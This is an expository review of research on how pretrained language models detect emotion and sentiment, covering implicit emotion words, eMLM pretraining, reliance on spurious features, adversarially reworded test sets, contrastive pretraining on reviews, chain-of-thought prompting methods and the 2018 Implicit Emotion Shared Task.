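A network that reads the vectors in sequence, such as an LSTM, can tell the two sentences apart. But the vectors carry no information about who did what, so the network has to learn from the labelled examples how word order affects meaning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, give an idea of how hard this is. They trained models on 20 sets of sentences to recognise grammatical distinctions, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. When the distinction was the only thing to learn, BERT and T5, another pretrained transformer, mastered it in all 20 sets, while an LSTM with GloVe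 vectors did so in only 11.

### Emotion words in context

Many emotion words suit several emotions, and contextual encoders can give such a word a different vector in each sentence. In GoEmotions, "Wash your damn hands" has the label anger, while a comment that begins with "Damn" and praises someone for "killing it" has the label joy. *Disambiguating Emotional Connotations of Words Using Contextualized Word Representations* (Hosseini and Staab, 2024) tests whether encoders reflect such differences before any fine-tuning on emotion.

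They looked for words in an emotion lexicon that often appeared in sentences with different emotion labels. Each word had to appear in at least 25 sentences for each of its emotions, and each emotion had to account for at least a fifth of the word's uses. "Crazy" qualified, with 75 angry sentences and 40 joyful ones. They found 133 such words in GoEmotions and 113 in SemEval 2018, a set of labelled tweets. They kept 90 and 80 of these for the final test.

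For each word, they took its vector from every sentence and used a clustering program to sort the vectors, without using the emotion labels, into as many groups as the word had emotions. They then paired each group with one emotion, choosing the pairing that gave the most matches. The match rate is the share of sentences whose vectors fell in the group paired with their emotion.

| Model | Match rate, GoEmotions | Match rate, SemEval 2018 | Average strongest bias, GoEmotions |
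|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.257 |
| BERT | 0.689 | 0.623 | 0.310 |
| XLNet | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.331 |
| GPT-2 | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.396 |

XLNet is a transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicts each word from the ones before it, so its vector for "damn" can't reflect the words that follow. This probably explains part of its poor result. For each model, the vectors came from the layer that worked best on a separate set of words. The final layer, which classifiers usually use, did poorly in all four models.

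The match rates are less impressive than they look, because when a word has two emotions, the best pairing always matches at least half of the sentences, even if the groups are random. The words had an average of 2.5 emotions in GoEmotions and 2.3 in SemEval, so GPT-2 was probably not far above that minimum. RoBERTa did clearly better, but still put about three in ten sentences in the wrong group.

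Hosseini and Staab define a word's bias towards an emotion as the share of its sentences expressing other emotions that are wrongly grouped with that emotion. The table's last column is the average of each word's strongest bias. In GoEmotions, BERT and RoBERTa leaned most towards anger, and XLNet and GPT-2 towards joy. All four models had little bias towards fear or sadness. The words "damn", "freak" and "creep" leaned strongly towards anger, and "scream" towards fear. Hosseini and Staab suggest that these words appeared most often with those emotions in the pretraining text, where "damn" tends to appear near other swear words. This is plausible, but they didn't check the pretraining text.

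The study shows that an encoder's vector for an emotion word partly reflects the surrounding sentence, but not that the encoder recognises emotion in events. The labels apply to whole sentences, many of which may contain other emotion words. Attention can mix information from those words into the vector for "damn". In "Damn, I'm so happy", for example, the vector could reflect joy only because of "happy".

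Hosseini and Staab also used their groups to replace the lexicon's fixed scores with scores for the different emotions that a word suggests. This raised the macro-F1 of a simple lexicon-only classifier from 0.324 to 0.382 on GoEmotions sentences that contained one of the words. On the same sentences, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.621 without a lexicon, 0.631 with the original and 0.636 with the new one. So the fine-tuned encoder already had most of the useful information in the lexicon.

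### Pretraining on hidden emotion words

Changing an encoder's pretraining is a more direct way to teach it about emotion. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and *eMLM* (Sosea and Caragea, 2021) hides emotion words more often than others. To predict the missing word in "I felt so ___ when my wife left", a model has to use the event. Implicit text also requires a model to infer the emotion from the surrounding text.

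BERT normally hides each word with a probability of 15%. In eMLM, short for emotion masked language modelling, every EmoLex word has a higher probability k, and the other words have a lower one to compensate. For a sentence of |S| words, |E| of them emotion words, the probability for each of the others is

max(0.15 × |S| − k × |E|, 0) / (|S| − |E|).

Sosea and Caragea give the example "They look absolutely perfect together I hope its that way in real life too". Two of its 14 words, "perfect" and "hope", are in EmoLex. If each of these is hidden with probability k = 0.5, the probability for each of the other 12 is (2.1 − 1)/12, or about 9%. Training still hides about 15% of the words overall and takes no more computation than usual.

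They pretrained BERT from scratch in this way on its original sources, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Average F1 on GoEmotions rose from 0.462 to 0.476, though it stayed at 0.49 for sadness and at zero for grief. On CancerEmo, a set of sentences from an online community for people with cancer and other diseases, average F1 rose from 0.701 to 0.718. Hiding emotion words too often lowered the GoEmotions score, which fell to 0.412 with k at 0.9. If emotion words rarely appear in its input, a model may learn too little about how they affect the rest of a sentence.

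Another test measured reliance on emotion words more directly. Sosea and Caragea took sentences from film reviews that a model had classified correctly and blanked out an emotion word, or a random word if there was none. Ordinary BERT then misclassified 9.8% of its sentences, and the eMLM version 5.4%. Replacing words with synonyms affected both models equally, so eMLM seems to have reduced reliance on emotion words in particular. But the model may have shifted its reliance to other opinion words, such as "charming" in a review that loses "wonderful", without getting any better at understanding events.

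*LEIA* (2023), an emotion classifier for social media, used eMLM in its design. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) instead trains text models on spoken language, using emotion labels from large language models. This avoids a limitation of eMLM, which can provide extra training only on the words in its lexicon.

### Knowledge that fine-tuning does not use

Even if an encoder contains information about events, fine-tuning may produce a classifier that ignores it. Lovering and colleagues describe an example of this in BERT. Earlier researchers had used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". In about 90% of the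 training examples where the two sentences shared their words, the first implied the second, so a classifier could label most of these examples correctly from the shared words alone.

A successful probe is also limited evidence that an encoder contains a property, because the probe may have learned the property from its own training examples. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes extensive criticism of probing as a measure of what an encoder contains. Researchers have therefore tested directly which of two features a model relies on when it could use either.

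In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one predicted the label equally well. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", while the other sentences had neither feature. In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels, so the model's answers showed which feature it had learned. The researchers compared the published version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, with versions they had pretrained on between one million and one billion words.

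Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label. But when a superficial feature also predicted it, all the versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the superficial feature. Only the published RoBERTa tended to use the grammatical feature, and it still often used the superficial one. So a model can represent a feature long before it tends to use it.

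Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to switch to grammar. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the training data with sentences where only the grammatical feature gave the right label. Models pretrained on a billion words switched when this share was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched when it was between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on a million words never fully switched.

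The published RoBERTa usually did not rely on the word "the", even when its presence predicted the label perfectly. This is encouraging, but "the" has little to do with meaning, and a model that has learned not to rely on it may still rely on "happy". Warstadt and colleagues also expect models to need more pretraining to learn features that depend on world knowledge than to learn grammatical ones. Recognising sadness in a description of a funeral surely depends on such knowledge.

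Lovering and colleagues tried to predict which feature a model will use from how hard each feature is to learn. To measure difficulty, they trained a classifier to detect each feature and counted the bits needed to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. This count is the feature's description length (MDL). A higher MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is the superficial cue and t is the true feature, means that the true feature is easier to learn relative to the cue.

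In an artificial task with sequences of ten numbers, the cue was the presence of a 2. When the true feature was just as simple, the presence of a 1, the network learned to use only that feature once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, its description length was about a thousand times that of the cue, and the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

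Across the 20 sets of sentences, models needed fewer counterexamples when the true feature was relatively easy to learn. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5. Lovering and colleagues point out that the correlation does not prove that ease of learning causes models to prefer a feature. If it does, pretraining that made events easier to recognise would reduce reliance on emotion words without any change to the labelled data.

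The counterexamples used by Lovering and colleagues contained the cue without the true feature, as misleading text does. Implicit text does the reverse, containing the true feature without the cue. They tested that case only with number sequences, where networks also did poorly when the true feature was hard to learn.

Real training sets often contain a few counterexamples by accident. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that these counterexamples explain much of the apparent robustness of pretrained models. They trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where shared words are a misleading clue. BERT scored 62.5% and the larger version of RoBERTa 77.1%, while a BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

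MultiNLI has about 393,000 training examples, of which 727 resemble the misleading ones in HANS. Tu and colleagues removed examples that contradicted the shared-words rule, starting with those whose two sentences shared the most words. At a removal rate of 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare exceptions, but they still needed some of those exceptions in the training data.

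The results also depended on the kind of exception. Tu and colleagues tested whether models could tell if two questions meant the same thing when they used the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training set had 247 comparable pairs with different meanings, but BERT scored only 36.1%, and pretraining brought little or no improvement. When the researchers trained models directly on each kind of exception, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences follow a handful of patterns. On the more varied questions, they struggled to reach 90% even with nearly 12,000 examples. Implicit emotion is probably more like the questions, because the events that suggest an emotion are so varied.

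Longer training helped with the exceptions. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers usually stop training when the ordinary score levels off, so they may stop before the model has learned much from the exceptions. Training on several related tasks at once also helped when exceptions were very rare.

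Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge the encoder already had. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. RoBERTa's nearest neighbours for "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointed" and "flawed" afterwards. Accuracy was 95.7% on reviews that followed the same pattern, but 53.3% on ordinary reviews that contained one of the two words.

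The pretrained encoder contained enough information for much higher accuracy. When Chew and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only a final classification layer, accuracy on the ordinary reviews was 77.3%. When they trained the whole model but penalised changes to the encoder's parameters, it was 91.3%, close to the 95.6% of a model trained on unselected reviews. This penalty could help with an emotion dataset that happens to link a topic to an emotion. It would probably help less with words like "happy", which a pretrained encoder already associates with joy.

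Protecting the pretrained encoder also preserves any misleading associations it has learned. *LEVI* (2024) draws on earlier theory to argue that unreliable features from pretraining can affect a fine-tuned model even when the fine-tuning data don't support them. An encoder that links "damn" to anger may keep doing so if "damn" rarely appears in the fine-tuning data.

Most of these experiments used models from 2018 to 2020, but later work suggests that the preference is not limited to those models or to ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' approach to training by reward and found a similar preference for easily extracted features. But the effect on larger models can be modest. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained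 Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data with varying amounts of spurious correlation. On one instruction-following task, models trained on pairs of better and worse answers had an average accuracy of 0.401 when 10% of the data had the spurious pattern and 0.371 when 90% did.

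## How far does accuracy fall when emotion words are rephrased away?

Sosea and Caragea tested how much classifiers rely on emotion words by having people reword texts from GoEmotions and CancerEmo to avoid them, instead of deleting the words.

### Rewording a text until BERT fails

The researchers first fine-tuned BERT separately on GoEmotions and CancerEmo. It correctly classified 1,745 of 3,067 test texts in GoEmotions and 1,603 of 2,254 in CancerEmo. Over three months, five undergraduates then reworded the texts that BERT had got right. They saw each text with its label and wrote a version meant to keep the meaning and emotion but use fewer emotion words. A program immediately showed them whether BERT still chose the right label and how confident it was. If BERT was still right, the annotator tried again, up to four attempts in all.

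The post about a wife leaving and a relapse took all four rounds:

| Version | Main change | BERT's confidence in sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.78 |
| Round 1 | Drops "broken" and "not seeing a point anymore" | 0.47 |
| Round 2 | "Relapse" becomes "stop being clean", and "leaving" becomes "abandoning me" | 0.42 |
| Round 3 | "Abandoning me" becomes "not wanting to be with me" | 0.48 |
| Round 4 | "Stop being clean" becomes "pick up my old habits" | 0.23 |

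A round succeeded only if BERT had higher confidence in a wrong emotion than in the right one, which happened here in round 4. The largest drop came in round 1, when the annotator removed the only words about how the writer felt. Later edits changed how the text described the events. A reader can still work out what the "old habits" were because the text keeps "clean for 7 years", but BERT apparently needed a more direct description.

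This fits a result in *World Properties without World Models*, where averaged static word vectors recovered much of the emotion in stories whose writers had to avoid the emotion word. In other texts, a single edit was enough to lower a model's confidence sharply. For example, BERT's confidence in gratitude fell from 0.99 for "Easy money, thank you" to 0.21 when "thank you" was changed to "shout out to you".

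### The fall in each round

The test set for each round contains the latest version of every text that BERT originally got right, plus the unchanged texts that it got wrong. The scores below are macro-F1. OPT-IML is an open model trained to follow instructions on about 2,000 language tasks. Both OPT-IML and ChatGPT received a prompt with a list of emotions and no examples.

| Model | Original | Back-translated | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
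|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GoEmotions** | | | | | | |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| OPT-IML | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| **CancerEmo** | | | | | | |
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
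| OPT-IML | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Every model scored far lower at the end than at the start. eMLM, the version of BERT pretrained to predict hidden emotion words, did best in round 4 among the small models trained only on the original texts, with scores of 0.10 and 0.12.

The back-translated column is a control for the effect of rewording alone. Sosea and Caragea had a program translate the texts into German and back, with a setting that made its word choices more varied. The vocabulary changed noticeably, but BERT's F1 fell by only 0.04 and 0.02, so unfamiliar wording does little harm by itself. Back-translation also kept many of the emotion words, as a control for removing them should. However, the back-translated versions were not selected for making BERT fail, so the control can't show how much of the later fall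 comes from selection.

The annotators cut the average number of words per text that EmoLex links to the text's own label from about 0.6 after round 1 to about 0.33 after round 4. So even the final versions were not all implicit. By then, misleading texts were nearly as common as explicit ones. Some of the misleading texts may come from negation, which became more common in round 1. For example, changing "I feel good" to "I don't feel bad at all" replaces a matching word with a misleading one. Sosea and Caragea give no separate scores for explicit, implicit and misleading texts, so the fall combines the effects of losing a useful cue and gaining a false one.

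The original texts also give only limited evidence of reliance on emotion words. In GoEmotions, 51% of the texts that BERT classified correctly (886 of 1,745) were explicit, compared with about a third of those it got wrong. BERT classified the other 859 correctly without a matching emotion word. It may have used other lexical cues, including obvious ones such as "thank you", which the count may miss because gratitude is not among the emotions in EmoLex.

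### How much of the fall is built in

We can't infer from BERT's score of 0.05 that it almost always fails on implicit emotion, because the annotators kept rewording each text until BERT failed. BERT still classified only 93 GoEmotions texts correctly after all four rounds of rewording. The copy of BERT that the annotators worked against could therefore get at most those 93 of the 3,067 texts in the final set right, or 3%, whatever its real ability.

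The number of texts that the annotators had made that copy misclassify determines its accuracy after each round. On GoEmotions, its accuracy was 57% at the start and must have been 40% after one round, 17% after two, 8% after three and 3% after four. The published F1 scores are averages over five training runs, but they fall in nearly the same way. The match is worse for CancerEmo, where the counts imply an accuracy of about 17% after round 2 and the published F1 is 0.45. Retraining BERT may explain some of that gap, since a new copy need not fail on the same texts, but the gap is surprisingly large.

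The final sets also include every original text that BERT had missed. These make up 43% of the GoEmotions set and 29% of the CancerEmo set. They were not especially low in emotion words, averaging about 0.6 matching words each, about as many as the round 1 rephrasings. Many were presumably hard for other reasons, such as ambiguity or a wrong label.

Round 1 gives the fairest estimate, because its test set includes all the first rephrasings, whether or not they fooled BERT. Each rephrasing was meant to preserve the emotion of a text BERT had classified correctly, yet BERT misclassified about 30% of them in GoEmotions and 31% in CancerEmo. These figures are probably a little high, because the annotators had learned from earlier texts what tended to fool BERT, and some of BERT's correct answers on the originals were lucky.

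Selection explains less of ChatGPT's fall, because the annotators never saw its answers. The unchanged texts can't explain the fall, since they are in both the original and final sets. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the drop from 0.63 to 0.17 on GoEmotions equals about 1,400 of the 3,067 texts, all of which must be among the 1,745 reworded ones. ChatGPT would then have gone from at least 81% correct on the reworded texts to at most 19%. The same calculation for CancerEmo gives 80% and 20%. These estimates are rough, because macro-F1 gives rare emotions extra weight, but the fall is clearly large.

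One explanation is that ChatGPT relied on much the same words as BERT. Another is that many of the reworded texts no longer expressed the original emotion clearly, in which case any careful reader would also do badly.

### Is the emotion still there?

Sosea and Caragea had a separate group of annotators judge whether the original and reworded versions of 175 examples from each collection had similar meanings and expressed the same emotion. Their agreement with the students had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The share of the students' rephrasings that experts accepted had risen from 86% to 96% over three rounds of training.

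These checks make it unlikely that most rephrasings were careless. But someone who has just read "I am just broken" knows the writer is sad and can easily find the same sadness in the version about old habits, while a classifier gets only that second version. A fairer test would give people the reworded texts alone, with the same list of emotions, and score their answers the same way as a model's. The paper doesn't report a human score from such a test, so we don't know whether 0.17 is far below what people would achieve.

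The two published examples suggest the rephrasing lost some meaning. Without "not seeing a point anymore," the text no longer expresses the writer's hopelessness, which was strong evidence of sadness. "Shout out to you" can express admiration as well as thanks. Small changes like these matter when a model must choose one label from several similar ones.

The original labels are another source of error, and the paper doesn't describe any recheck of them. One example in its prompts, "It is so awesome to hear news like yours!", is labeled surprise, though many readers would choose joy. Texts with doubtful labels are more likely to be among those BERT missed, all of which went into the final set unchanged.

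Models do much better on texts that were not chosen to fool them. *From Context to Emotion*, by Boutouta, Lakhfif and colleagues, used the self-reports in ISEAR that contained no explicit emotion words. Fine-tuned BERT reached 70% accuracy and RoBERTa 71%. GPT-4 Turbo, used through ChatGPT with no training on the task, reached 77% on a separate sample of 700 texts. Random guessing among the seven emotions would score about 14%.

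This comparison has limits. The people who wrote the ISEAR texts were asked for a situation that had caused a given emotion, so the texts tend to contain clear evidence of it. Joy is also easy to identify because it is the only pleasant emotion on the list. ChatGPT's F1 was 0.94 for joy but 0.59 for shame. And Boutouta and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on texts that had been through the same filter, so it couldn't learn to rely on the missing words as it could in GoEmotions. Even so, the result shows that BERT can learn a good deal about emotion from texts without explicit emotion words, which would be hard to guess from the near-zero scores.

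The rephrasing experiment therefore shows that BERT's correct answers frequently depend on particular words, which a classifier's ordinary test score hides. Other models share enough of this weakness that texts chosen to defeat BERT also defeat them. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the models often "lack understanding of emotions". The size of the fall in the later rounds doesn't measure how often any of these models fails on naturally occurring implicit text. Ranking BERT against the others on these sets is also unfair, because the sets were built from BERT's failures.

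The paper's scores are also a poor guide to current systems, because BERT dates from 2018 and OPT-IML from 2022, and the paper doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT it used.

### Training and prompting with rephrased examples

Sosea and Caragea also tried to reduce the reliance on wording. Annotators reworded 500 training texts from each collection, and the researchers added a term to the loss that penalises a model for treating different rephrasings of one text differently. If p_j and p_k are the probabilities that the model assigns to the emotions for rephrasings j and k, the total loss is

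L = cross-entropy on the original texts + Σ KL(p_j, p_k),

where the sum covers pairs of rephrasings of the same text. Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

The second term rewards a model for giving consistent predictions across rephrasings, even if they are wrong. It does not penalize a model that gives every rephrasing of a sad text the same high probability of joy. The term can help only if the model already classifies one of the rephrasings correctly, perhaps because that one resembles the original, and then learns to classify the others the same way.

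In round 4, this training raised BERT's F1 from 0.05 to 0.08 on GoEmotions and from 0.09 to 0.15 on CancerEmo. RoBERTa's rose from 0.06 to 0.11 on GoEmotions and from 0.11 to 0.15 on CancerEmo. Most models also did as well or slightly better on the original texts. But scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between training runs, so some of the gains could be noise. The training rephrasings came from the same kind of contest with BERT as the test ones, so this should have been an easy test of the method.

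For OPT-IML, the researchers added a rephrasing of each labeled example to the prompt, along with a statement that both texts expressed the same emotion because they meant the same thing. Compared with ordinary examples, this raised F1 in round 4 from 0.15 to 0.19 on GoEmotions and from 0.17 to 0.20 on CancerEmo. The gain on GoEmotions was larger in round 2, from 0.34 to 0.41.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set raised OPT-IML's score on the original CancerEmo texts from 0.71 without training to 0.80, but its score on the hard round 4 texts went from 0.15 to 0.14. Much of what it learned evidently didn't carry over to these texts. This would fit with it having learned more about emotion words, but it could also have learned the same mistakes as BERT from the same labels.

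### Reviews without opinion words

Product reviews provide similar evidence without the adversarial selection. The task is sentiment analysis, which is simpler than emotion classification because the labels are usually positive, negative and neutral. Opinion words such as "great" and "dreadful" have the same role as emotion words.

In *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied two standard collections of restaurant and laptop reviews. The task for each item is to identify the sentiment towards one aspect of the restaurant or laptop, such as the service or the battery. They found no opinion word about that aspect in 27% of the restaurant items and 30% of the laptop items. One such item reads "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away". In another, the reviewer says that a laptop's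 battery lasts about an hour, which readers can recognise as a complaint only if they know how long laptop batteries usually last.

They reported accuracy separately for items with opinion words (explicit) and without them (implicit):

| Model | Restaurants, explicit | Restaurants, implicit | Laptops, explicit | Laptops, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAE-LSTM, an older network | 84.2% | 53.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% |
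| BERT | 92.7% | 63.7% | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| BERT with extra reviews | 93.7% | 67.8% | 83.8% | 75.9% |
| BERT with extra reviews and contrastive loss | 94.4% | 72.3% | 84.7% | 77.6% |

BERT's accuracy was 29 percentage points lower on implicit items than on explicit ones for restaurants, and 14 points lower for laptops. These reviews give a more natural estimate of the gap than the round 4 scores, since nobody wrote or chose them to fool a model. The gap may still overstate the effect of missing opinion words. Neutral items, which are the least likely to contain an opinion word, make up 21% of the restaurant collection and 34% of the laptop one. If many implicit items are neutral, part of the gap comes from how hard it is to tell a neutral remark from a mild complaint.

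The last two rows of the table show the effect of more training data. Li and colleagues collected five-star and one-star reviews from Yelp and Amazon, split them into sentences, and gave each sentence the sentiment of its whole review. This produced about 1.56 million restaurant sentences and 0.51 million laptop sentences. The labels are noisy, because a one-star review can praise the dessert. But the method labels implicit sentences without extra annotation. For example, a sentence about a waiter walking away is labeled negative because its review gave one star.

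They then pretrained BERT further on these sentences with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of sentences with the same label and pushes the others apart. For a batch of sentences with vectors s_i, the similarity of sentence c to sentence i, relative to the rest of the batch, is

P(i, c) = exp(s_i · s_c / τ) / Σ_{b ≠ i} exp(s_i · s_b / τ),

where τ is a constant, set to 0.07, that controls how sharply the formula favours the closest sentences. The loss for sentence i is −log of the average P(i, c) over the other sentences with its label. To reduce it, the model must place "the waiter walked away" near "the service was dreadful", even though the two share hardly any words. Two further tasks, reconstructing the review and predicting hidden aspect words, preserve other information about the sentence.

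Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on implicit restaurant items and 9.2 on implicit laptop items, but by only about 2 points on explicit ones. Much of the implicit gain came from the extra reviews. When Li and colleagues trained on the same reviews with an ordinary classification loss, implicit accuracy still rose by 4.1 and 7.5 points. The contrastive loss added the other 4.5 and 1.7 points, which is only 12 of the 267 implicit restaurant items and three of the 174 implicit laptop items.

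Results from a small transformer with no general pretraining support the same reading. It scored 49% and 43% on implicit items without the extra reviews, and 69% and 73% after contrastive pretraining on them. It then did better than ordinary BERT on implicit items but still worse on explicit ones. So a model's weakness on implicit text may be due in large part to having seen few labelled examples of it.

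The pretraining also helped with reviews whose opinion words could mislead a classifier. A review can praise the food and criticise the service, so a classifier that uses any nearby opinion word will sometimes pick the wrong one. On test sets altered to check for this error, BERT's accuracy on restaurant reviews fell from 83% to 55%, while the contrastively pretrained version's fell from 89% to 80%.

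### Three-step prompting

Large language models offered another approach because they can write out an inference before giving a label. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) notes that early models generally did poorly on implicit sentiment without training on the domain. In *Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to improve performance with THOR (three-hop reasoning), which divides the task into three prompts.

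Their example is a review that says a new phone can "be just put in my pocket". Asked directly for the sentiment, the model answers that it is neutral, because the sentence only states a fact. With the three prompts, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The first prompt asks which aspect of the phone the sentence mentions. The model answers that it is the size or portability.
2. The second asks what opinion common sense suggests about that aspect, and why. The model answers that the opinion is good, because a small phone is easy to carry.
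3. The third asks for the sentiment, given that opinion. The model answers that it is positive.

Each prompt includes the earlier answers. At each step, the model generates several answers, and the method keeps one that agrees with the majority.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 50 points, but this compares GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with a BERT-based model that had received no training on the task. The effect of the prompts is clearer when the model stays the same. These are F1 scores on implicit items for Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model with 11 billion parameters:

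| Setting | Restaurants, direct → three steps | Laptops, direct → three steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 45.3 → 52.8 | 33.7 → 40.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 75.1 → 79.7 | 78.9 → 82.4 |

The three steps added about 4 to 7 points, while fine-tuning added around 30 to 45. In a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5 with only 250 million parameters, the steps raised the score by less than a point for restaurants and lowered it by nearly nine for laptops, perhaps because a small model writes poor intermediate answers. Fei and colleagues report a lead of about 6.7 points over the earlier method, but this is only approximate because they compare their F1 scores with Li and colleagues' accuracies on implicit items.

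Their error analysis also bears on the emotion results. Most of GPT-3's remaining mistakes came from faulty labels rather than failures of reasoning, and they suggest that fine-tuned Flan-T5 may have scored well partly by learning the same faulty labels. As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors, so a hard test set that keeps every item an older model missed will contain many mislabeled items.

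Later work casts doubt on whether these particular three steps matter. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in its own way before answering. On implicit restaurant items, a Llama-3 model had an F1 of 55.4 without reasoning, 63.3 with one chain of thought, 67.8 with a majority vote over several chains, and 66.3 with the three-step method. Voting also scored slightly higher on laptop items and with Llama-2, but with GPT-3.5 the three-step method led by about 2.5 to 3 points. Reasoning before answering clearly helped, but the choice of steps made little consistent difference.

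Ren and colleagues propose a method of their own, CAPITAL, because a majority vote can repeat a bias that most of the chains share. The model writes 20 chains, and a clustering program sorts them into eight groups. For the central chain of each group, the method retrieves training examples with similar mistakes and asks the model five times to improve its reasoning. The final score for a label y is

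Σ_k (size of group k / 20) × (share of the five revised answers that are y).

With Llama-3, CAPITAL reached 71.6 on implicit restaurant items and 73.7 on implicit laptop items, the best results in the comparison. Its reported score of 94.6 on all restaurant items is hard to reconcile with the 71.6. About 24% of those items are implicit, so even a perfect result on the explicit ones would give an overall accuracy of about 93%. F1 can differ from accuracy, but the result needs confirmation. CAPITAL's use of corrected mistakes from the training data may also explain some of its lead.

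*RVISA* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a different weakness, which is that the intermediate steps Flan-T5 writes for itself are often repetitive or too thin to trust. To address this, a larger model writes the three-step explanations, and Flan-T5 learns both to reproduce them and to predict the sentiment. An extra training signal indicates whether the larger model's answer was correct, so that faulty explanations do less harm. At test time, Flan-T5 gives only the label. The explanations serve as richer training data for implicit text, much as the star ratings did for BERT.

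High scores on implicit reviews are also less informative when most of the reviews have the same label. *Exploring the Power of Large Language Models for Vietnamese Implitcit Sentiment Analysis* (Luu and Dang, 2025) tested newer models on 302 Vietnamese product reviews, many of them sarcastic. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 87% accuracy, but 260 of the reviews were negative, so always answering "negative" would have scored 86%.

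## What do models use when the emotion word is masked?

Sosea and Caragea's annotators reworded texts by hand, which is slow. A program can remove emotion words much faster by hiding, or masking, them. The hidden word also supplies the label, so nobody has to annotate the text, and nobody picks texts to defeat a particular model. Klinger and colleagues used this method for their 2018 contest, the Implicit Emotion Shared Task, in which 30 teams built programs to identify the emotion of a tweet's missing word. The best programs scored far higher than people did, although the task was meant to require an understanding of events.

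### The 2018 contest

The organisers searched Twitter for 21 emotion words directly followed by "that", "because" or "when", since the rest of such a tweet is likely to describe what caused the emotion. The words covered anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The organisers discarded tweets with more than one emotion word and replaced the word in each remaining tweet with a marker.

One of the organisers' examples is "It's [mask] when you feel like you are invisible to others", which suggests sadness. In another, a stepmother comes home from work and finds that "the boys" didn't go to Austin with the writer. Her emotion takes more inference. She could be angry or sad, but the organisers reason that she is probably happy because the boys are at home.

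The organisers gave teams 153,383 tweets for training and 9,591 for development, then tested the teams' programs on another 28,757. The six emotions were about equally common. The organisers' baseline, a classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, had a macro-F1 of 0.599, and nineteen teams beat it. The winner scored 0.715 and the runner-up 0.711, a difference that was not statistically significant.

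The organisers tested people on 900 of the tweets, 50 for each combination of an emotion and one of the three linking words. At least three people guessed the emotion of each tweet. Their macro-F1 was 0.45, and the right emotion was among their top two guesses 57% of the time.

The gap between 0.45 and 0.599 overstates the baseline's lead, because the two scores come from different sets of tweets. The organisers also report the accuracy of both on the same 900:

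| Word after the mask | People | Baseline | Share of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | 51% | 50% | 20% |
| "when" | 49% | 53% | 33% |
| "that" | 41% | 60% | 47% |

On average, people were right 47% of the time and the baseline 54%. The baseline did no better than people when "because" introduced a reason, and most of its lead came from tweets with "that". A classifier that uses only words and word pairs can represent very little about an event, so it was probably using the wording around the mask. The winning system presumably beat people on all three kinds of tweet, but nearly half of its test tweets were the kind with "that", on which even the baseline beat people.

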